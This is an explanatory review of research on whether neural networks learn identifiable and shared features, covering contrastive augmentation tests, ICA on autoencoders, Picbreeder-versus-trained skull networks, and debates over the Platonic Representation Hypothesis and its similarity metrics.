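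The guarantee covers the content as a whole, not each factor within it. If the content is shape and size, different units may track different mixtures of the two. Style may also remain decodable from the features. In tests on artificial data, the learned features always explained at least 98 per cent of the variance in content. They explained 6 or 7 per cent of the variance in style when all the factors were independent, 37 per cent when the factors within each block depended on one another, and 80 per cent when content also influenced style. In that last case, a probe that decodes style from the features may be predicting it from the content.

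To test real augmentations, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as hares and teapots, using factors that depend on one another. They compared pairs made by ordinary augmentations with pairs made by changing the factors and generating a new picture.

| How the two pictures in a pair differ | Kind of object, accuracy in per cent | Background colour, variance explained in per cent |
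|---|---|---|
| Colour factors changed | 100 | 0 |
| Colours distorted in the picture | 42 | 1 |
| Position factors changed | 100 | 97 |
| Small crops of the picture | 14 | 100 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 100 | 2 |

The kind of object is content in every row, so the theorem predicts that the network will keep it. The network did keep it whenever the factors themselves changed. With small crops alone, accuracy was no better than guessing among seven kinds, because the network matched the crops by their background colour. Distorting a picture's colours produces combinations that no setting of the factors could, which gives the network other ways to match pictures. Only crops and colour distortion together left the object as the most useful clue, which agrees with SimCLR's results on photographs.

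Real photographs add a further difficulty. One crop may contain an elephant and the other only grass, so the pair doesn't share the kind of animal. Adding noise to speech, as in wav2vec-Switch, probably fits the assumption of shared content better, because the words and voice stay the same unless the noise drowns them out. *Predictive Self-Supervised Learning Provably Identifies Stochastic Signals under Nuisance* (2026) gives a guarantee for networks that learn by prediction.

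### Consistent features and correct features

A network could learn the same features in every training run without those features matching the factors behind the data. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two properties. Features are statistically identifiable if every ideal training run yields the same ones, apart from a small error ε and a simple change such as a rotation. They are structurally identifiable if they also match the true factors.

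Consistency takes weaker assumptions. Suppose the data fix the network's final output, as when a masked autoencoder's best guess for a hidden pixel is its average value given the visible ones. If the layers after the representation stretch or shrink small distances by at most a factor of 1 + L, two ideal runs give the same representation up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error of

ε = C · √(2L + L²)

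where C doesn't depend on L. The bound is zero if later layers preserve distances exactly, but it grows quickly. It is 0.14C for distortions of 1 per cent and 0.46C for 10 per cent. ICA can then remove most of the remaining rotation.

For the features to be correct as well, the process g must nearly preserve distances too. The factors must be independent and not normally distributed, and the autoencoder must reconstruct its input perfectly. A white square sliding across a black background satisfies the condition on distances, since each small step flips the same number of pixels wherever the square is. With larger squares, the same step flips more pixels. Photographs are probably far from satisfying the condition, because moving an object changes the pixel values much more in bright light than in the dark.

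Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to the middle layer of plain autoencoders. They scored, from 0 to 1, how far each resulting feature depended on only one factor. On generated pictures of coloured shapes, ICA raised the score from 0.34 to 0.79. Its average score over four datasets was 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best of three autoencoders designed for disentanglement. But on the one dataset of real photographs, which shows a robot arm, ICA raised the score only from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers used labels to choose the best settings for every method, so these are best-case figures.

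Their largest test used a masked autoencoder for microscope pictures of cells. Such pictures differ between laboratory plates for technical reasons, which can hide the effect of altering a gene. A classifier had to recognise genetically altered cells on plates it had not trained on. Giving the features equal variance and then applying ICA improved its score for all six genes, by 0.01 to 0.07, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nearly two-thirds of the average gain came from equalising the variance alone. The true biological factors are unknown, so the improvement is only indirect evidence that ICA found them.

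### One skull, two networks

Identifiability theory is about whether the data determine the factors behind them. A related question is how much a network's outputs reveal about its internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, which is its complete output. Each unit's activations across all pixels also form a picture, so a person can look at every step of the computation.

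One network of each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose favourites from 15 pictures, the program made random changes to the networks behind them, and the user chose again, usually with no particular goal. The study uses pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. To make the other network of each pair, Kumar and colleagues converted the bred network into standard layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture.

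The bred and trained networks produce skulls that look identical, but their units differ. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric, and many units show fine, irregular patterns that cancel out by the end. Changing one weight in the bred network may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the whole picture.

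Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network represents one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that things which should be independent affect each other. A small example shows how fracture can stay hidden. The formulas

w · |x| and w₁ · max(0, x) + w₂ · max(0, −x)

give the same result for every x if w₁ = w₂ = w. Changing w alters both sides of the picture equally, whereas changing w₁ alters only the right. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent in what they output but different under intervention. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nelson and colleagues. Large areas of the skull picture have a single colour, so the later layers must merge many different positions, which is the opposite of preserving distances.

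The trained network probably isn't orderly in some rotated set of directions either. Kumar and colleagues looked at its principal components, which were slightly more orderly than its units but much less orderly than the bred network's units. They also changed the weights along random directions, a test that favours no particular set of units. The bred network's skull stayed symmetric, while the trained network's fell apart. Networks with a standard activation function were also disordered, so the unusual functions in the bred networks aren't the cause.

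The comparison has other weaknesses. It covers only three pictures, and the researchers judged the units and weight changes by eye and chose which to display, although they published all of the weight changes. The bred networks also had several advantages. People had selected them over many generations, symmetry had appeared in the skull's ancestors long before the skull, and the trained networks used a layout derived from the bred ones. Gradient descent itself may not explain the difference. In an earlier study, the breeding algorithm produced bloated networks when it had to reach a fixed target picture without people choosing, which suggests that having a fixed target matters more than the training method.

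The most important doubt is whether any of this applies to networks that learn from millions of pictures. A network that has to draw one skull gains nothing from representing symmetry, because memorising both halves works just as well. For a network that has to draw many different skulls, representing symmetry might be easier than memorising every half. Kumar and colleagues consider this possible and suggest testing it, but did not do so. Their evidence from large models comes from the models' outputs. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, and its successor GPT-4 got both right. GPT-4 could have had a single procedure for adding, or more separate ones than GPT-3.

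They argue that fracture should make a network worse at learning and at handling unfamiliar cases. The skull experiments don't test this directly, because they show what happens when weights change at random, not how fast either network learns a new picture. Fracture would be a more immediate problem for anyone who studies features. If a network represented "face" in several unconnected pieces, a probe could succeed by finding only one of them, and erasing that piece might change nothing.

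## Whether different networks learn the same features

The two skull networks drew the same picture with very different units. Larger networks sometimes show the opposite pattern. Separate research groups train them on different data and with different losses, yet some of their units respond to nearly the same things. Several researchers draw a conclusion about the world from such matches, in three steps:

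1. Independently trained networks come to represent data in similar ways.
2. The best explanation is that their data come from the same world.
3. The features they share therefore reflect that world.

If the argument works, researchers could look for the unknown factors behind ordinary photographs and recordings by comparing networks with one another.

### Two versions of the argument

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images, text or sound) are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows in the hypothesis.

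Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. They also gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and their captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different networks may learn similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions.

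They also prove convergence for an idealised world. This world is a sequence of events, and each modality records every event in its own way without merging any two. A contrastive learner has to tell pairs of events that occurred close together from random pairs. Its loss is lowest when the dot product of two representations equals, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability of finding a and b close together. Suppose a doorbell ringing and a dog barking each have probability 0.1, and the pair has probability 0.04. Independent events would give 0.01, so the PMI is log 4, or about 1.39. A camera and a microphone that both recorded every event would give the same probabilities, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities.

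Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real modalities, such as text and images, lose information. A caption can't convey everything about watching a solar eclipse, and a photograph can't convey a belief in free speech.

The natural abstraction hypothesis comes from research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, Wentworth (2021) uses "abstraction" to mean summarising the information about one part of the world that matters far away from it. These summaries are small, and a wide range of minds and machines should arrive at roughly the same ones. Wentworth suggests that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural" in this sense. *Natural Abstractions*, by Erik, Leon and Lawrence, gives the example of a mouse fleeing a cat, which needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each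 of the cat's hairs moves.

Erik and colleagues break the claim that different systems learn similar abstractions into several narrower ones. One is that most systems draw on the same small pool of information. Another is that this pool contains roughly separate items rather than a continuous range. The range could be continuous because one system might track a gear's speed and temperature while another tracks only a weighted sum of the two. Changing the weights gives endless alternatives, just as rotation gives endless mixtures of pose and lighting.

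A reader's comment under *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* similarly distinguishes the claim that useful abstractions exist from the stronger claim that there is only one useful set. A single network's success supports only the first claim, but agreement among many networks would support the second.

### Units that recur across networks

The most direct evidence comes from single units. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched several vision networks for units that respond similarly to the same pictures, and found shared units for patterns such as edges and faces. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to much larger networks.

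In one study, researchers gave two networks the same inputs and computed the correlation between every unit in one and every unit in the other. They counted two units as a match only if each had its highest correlation with the other.

This rule sets no minimum correlation, and the most strongly correlated pair always passes, so even unrelated networks produce some matches. Dravid and colleagues therefore repeated the search on untrained networks. They found few matches, and the number didn't grow steadily with size. Training must account for most of the matches in the trained networks.

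Among vision networks with 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched units followed

R = c · N^α

where N is the number of units, c is a constant, and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. With α at 0.6, a network with ten times as many units has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60 per cent. Matched units also became more selective as networks grew, while the others remained less selective.

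Dravid and colleagues suggest that the most useful features get their own units, while the rest share units in mixtures that differ from one network to another. Two networks could then have many features in common but few matching units. Sparse autoencoders might reveal the features that share units, but Aparin and colleagues found only a small overlap between the features that autoencoders found in HuBERT and Whisper. It is unclear how much of that difference comes from the networks, since retraining an autoencoder on the same network also changes the features it finds.

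### Counting shared neighbours

Most of the debate concerns whole representations. Huh and colleagues measured agreement by checking whether two networks place the same items close together. For each item i, let A(i) be its k nearest neighbours in one network and B(i) its k nearest neighbours in the other. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

score = (1/n) Σ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

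where n is the number of items. Suppose an image network represents each of five pictures by a single number, and a language model does the same for their captions.

| Item | Image network | Language model | Two nearest, image network | Two nearest, language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0 | 0 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 |
| Wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | cat, dog | 2 |
| Cat | 3 | 1 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 |
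| Car | 10 | 11 | bus, cat | bus, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | 12 | 10 | car, cat | car, wolf | 1 |

With k = 2, the networks share 8 of 10 neighbours, for a score of 0.8. If the second network's neighbours were random, each neighbour in the first network's list would have a k/(n − 1) chance of appearing in the second's. The chance level here is therefore 2/4, or 0.5.

With k = 1, the score drops to 0.4, against a chance level of 0.25. Both networks separate animals from vehicles, but they differ in which animals they represent as most alike, and the score at the larger k doesn't show this difference.

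For 1,024 items and k = 10, the chance level is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that scores for pictures and captions rose to only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

The score compares how two networks arrange their inputs, not the features themselves. Rotating a representation changes what every unit responds to but leaves the distances between inputs the same. Two networks could therefore score 1 even if none of their units match.

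### Similarity that arises by chance

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the distances between items rather than just the nearest neighbours. For each network, a program subtracts the average representation and makes a table K of the dot products between every pair of items. CKA treats the two tables as long lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

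CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ · ‖K_B‖)

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. One reason is width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly shuffling the items of one network as

√(d_A · d_B) / (n − 1)

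where d_A and d_B are the numbers of directions in which each network's activations effectively vary. With 1,024 items, two networks that each vary in 200 directions score about 0.2 by chance, and two that vary in 400 score about 0.4. The chance level for shared neighbours depends only on k and n.

The other reason is depth. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 24 layers give 288 comparisons, and doubling both depths gives 1,152, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

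To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues paired the pictures with random captions, found the highest score over all layers, and repeated this many times. They set a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of these random scores exceed. The corrected score is

max(0, (s − τ)/(1 − τ))

where s is the original score. For example, a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

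Shi and colleagues argue that the correction may have removed the trend in CKA. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the networks really agree. In the LLaMA family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. In the Pythia family, the correlation barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues used only the middle or last layer instead of the best one, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested.

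The LLaMA result rests on only three model sizes. The trend in shared neighbours is also uncertain, because in the BLOOMZ family it changed from 0.84 to −0.92 at the middle layer when Shi and colleagues didn't clip extreme activations. It remains unclear whether the overall arrangements converge as networks grow.

### From a thousand candidates to millions

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. When the number of candidates grew from the original 1,024 to 15 million, the score between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for k = 1.

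With 15 million candidates, a score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level. But in the examples that Koepke and colleagues inspected, most of the matches that remained in the larger collections were near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Koepke and colleagues use a picture of a car to explain why scores collapsed between vision networks and language models. In a small collection, any other car may be the nearest neighbour in both networks. In a large one, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption that mentions the same make.

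When the number of neighbours compared was always the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, the score between pictures and captions stayed about the same as the collection grew. The original result used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent, so it showed agreement on broad categories.

Shi and colleagues measured how fast agreement falls as the number of pictures compared grows from 256 to 16,384. They estimate that with ten times as many pictures, the agreement score between a vision network and a language model falls to about 27 per cent of its previous value, and the score between two vision networks falls to about 62 per cent. The score between language models that differ only in their random starting values falls to about 98 per cent, and chance agreement falls to 10 per cent. Different vision networks therefore also disagree about finer details, though much less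 than a vision network and a language model do.

Koepke and colleagues found the same fall for sound, using 100,000 captioned recordings. Stronger language models matched the audio network no better than weaker ones. The captions were short, which may limit how well any language model can match the audio.

Koepke and colleagues generated captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs and compared how vision and language networks ranked the distances between items. Longer captions improved agreement between the two kinds of network, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Across the whole collection, agreement reached 51 to 58 per cent of that between two vision networks. Within single categories it reached 77 to 85 per cent, so the networks share some fine structure.

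*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argued that the earlier studies had mixed up two questions. One is whether networks agree locally or across the whole collection. The other is whether they agree on which items are related or on the exact distances.

Relations across the whole collection were compared using the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every item. In the five-item example, the image network's tree links dog to wolf, wolf to cat, cat to car and car to bus. The language model's tree links dog to cat, cat to wolf, wolf to bus and bus to car. The trees share two of four links, wolf–cat and car–bus, for a score of 0.5.

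After the correction for chance, agreement on these links generally rose with the size of the networks, as agreement on neighbours did. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight:

w = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

D_A and D_B are a link's lengths in the two networks, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ here sets how much mismatch to tolerate. As the required agreement on length became stricter, the scores fell and the trend with size flattened. Some of this is inevitable, because with τ at 0.01, a 5 per cent difference in length reduces a link's weight to less than 1 per cent, so even networks with very similar distances would score badly.

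The tree is also less informative about the whole collection than it appears, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language networks shared, and both shared links in the five-item example are of this kind. The other links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of networks, but without a clear trend with size.

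Networks could also learn the same relations but represent them with different distances. In an artificial setting, Shi and colleagues proved that two contrastive losses give the same order of distances but stretch them differently. But after a simple rescaling, allowing for such stretching explained almost none of the remaining disagreement between real vision and language networks. The first premise therefore holds best for networks of the same modality. Across modalities, the evidence supports agreement on broad categories much better than convergence on one representation.

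### Other reasons for agreement

The second premise is that networks agree because of the world behind their data, but they can also agree because their data share the same selection bias. People choose what to photograph, where to stand and when to press record, so the probabilities in the PMI formula are those of recorded events. If people film their dogs mainly when the doorbell rings, networks trained on the videos will all overestimate how often dogs and doorbells occur together.

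Equipment can also lead different networks to learn the same features. Two networks trained on separate collections of photographs could both develop a unit that detects the colour fringes produced by camera lenses. The units would match because of the cameras rather than anything in the scenes.

Shared architecture may also make representations similar. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language models had more similar representations than trained ones. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared architecture and shared statistics in the data. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three language models of one general design with a fourth of a different design. CKA was higher among the first three than between any of them and the fourth, regardless of which organisations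 had trained them. The measure based on shared neighbours didn't show this difference. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that networks that learn to predict the same environment converge, within limits that depend on their architecture.

These results don't hold for single units, since Dravid and colleagues found few matching units between untrained networks. A shared design may make whole representations similar without giving the networks the same detectors.

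Whether networks learn the same features also depends on how they are trained. Shi and colleagues trained simple linear autoencoders many times on data from one source. Without weight decay, a common setting that keeps weights small, none of the 48 pairs of runs met their standards for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they used. With weight decay and enough data from the same source, the runs agreed reliably. Larger image networks were less sensitive to weight decay. When the training set was large, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without it.

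Measured agreement also depends on the test items, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) ranked the Wikipedia pictures by how closely four vision networks agreed on each one. Agreement between vision and language was up to twice as high for the top-ranked pictures as for the others. The top-ranked pictures may each show one clear object, which would fit both the common-world explanation and the explanation from photographers' habits, but Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what these pictures share.

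Brains could help rule out architecture as the cause, because they are built very differently from artificial networks. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis. But 22 of the studies measured agreement by fitting a linear map from a network's activations to brain activity, and such a map can fit better simply because the network has more activations. One study in the review controlled for this and found that the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. The language models had also learned from human-written text, so their data already reflected how human brains categorize the world.

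Even if the common world explains why networks learn similar representations, inferring a single underlying reality from that similarity needs more support. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to this inference and favours the more modest reading that networks may converge on the statistical structure that generates their observations. The work on identifiability also shows that features can be consistent without being correct.

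### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Many comparisons use networks that differ in design, data and training at once. A better experiment would train two designs on each of two collections, one of photographs that people chose to take and one of frames from cameras that record at fixed times. The test pictures would come from neither collection.

If networks agree because their data come from the same world, those trained on different collections should agree almost as well as those trained on the same one. If they agree because of how people chose the data, agreement should drop whenever the collections differ. If they agree because of their architecture, networks of the same design should agree best whatever their data, and should partly agree even before training.

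Researchers could test whether matching units reflect the recording equipment by changing one network's training data. Removing the green–magenta component from one image collection should eliminate any matches that depend on lens fringes, though it would also remove some real colours. For sound, researchers could train two networks on the same speakers recorded with different microphones. Units that still match would be less likely to be detecting the microphone.

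Generated scenes would allow the strictest test, because researchers would know the factors that make up each scene and could control how often they occur together. One network might learn from scenes where elephants mostly stand on grass, and another from scenes where they mostly stand on sand. If a unit in one network matches a unit in the other, and both respond to elephants on any background, that would be good evidence that the shared feature represents the animal. If units match only when both networks have seen elephants on grass, the match probably comes from how researchers composed the scenes.
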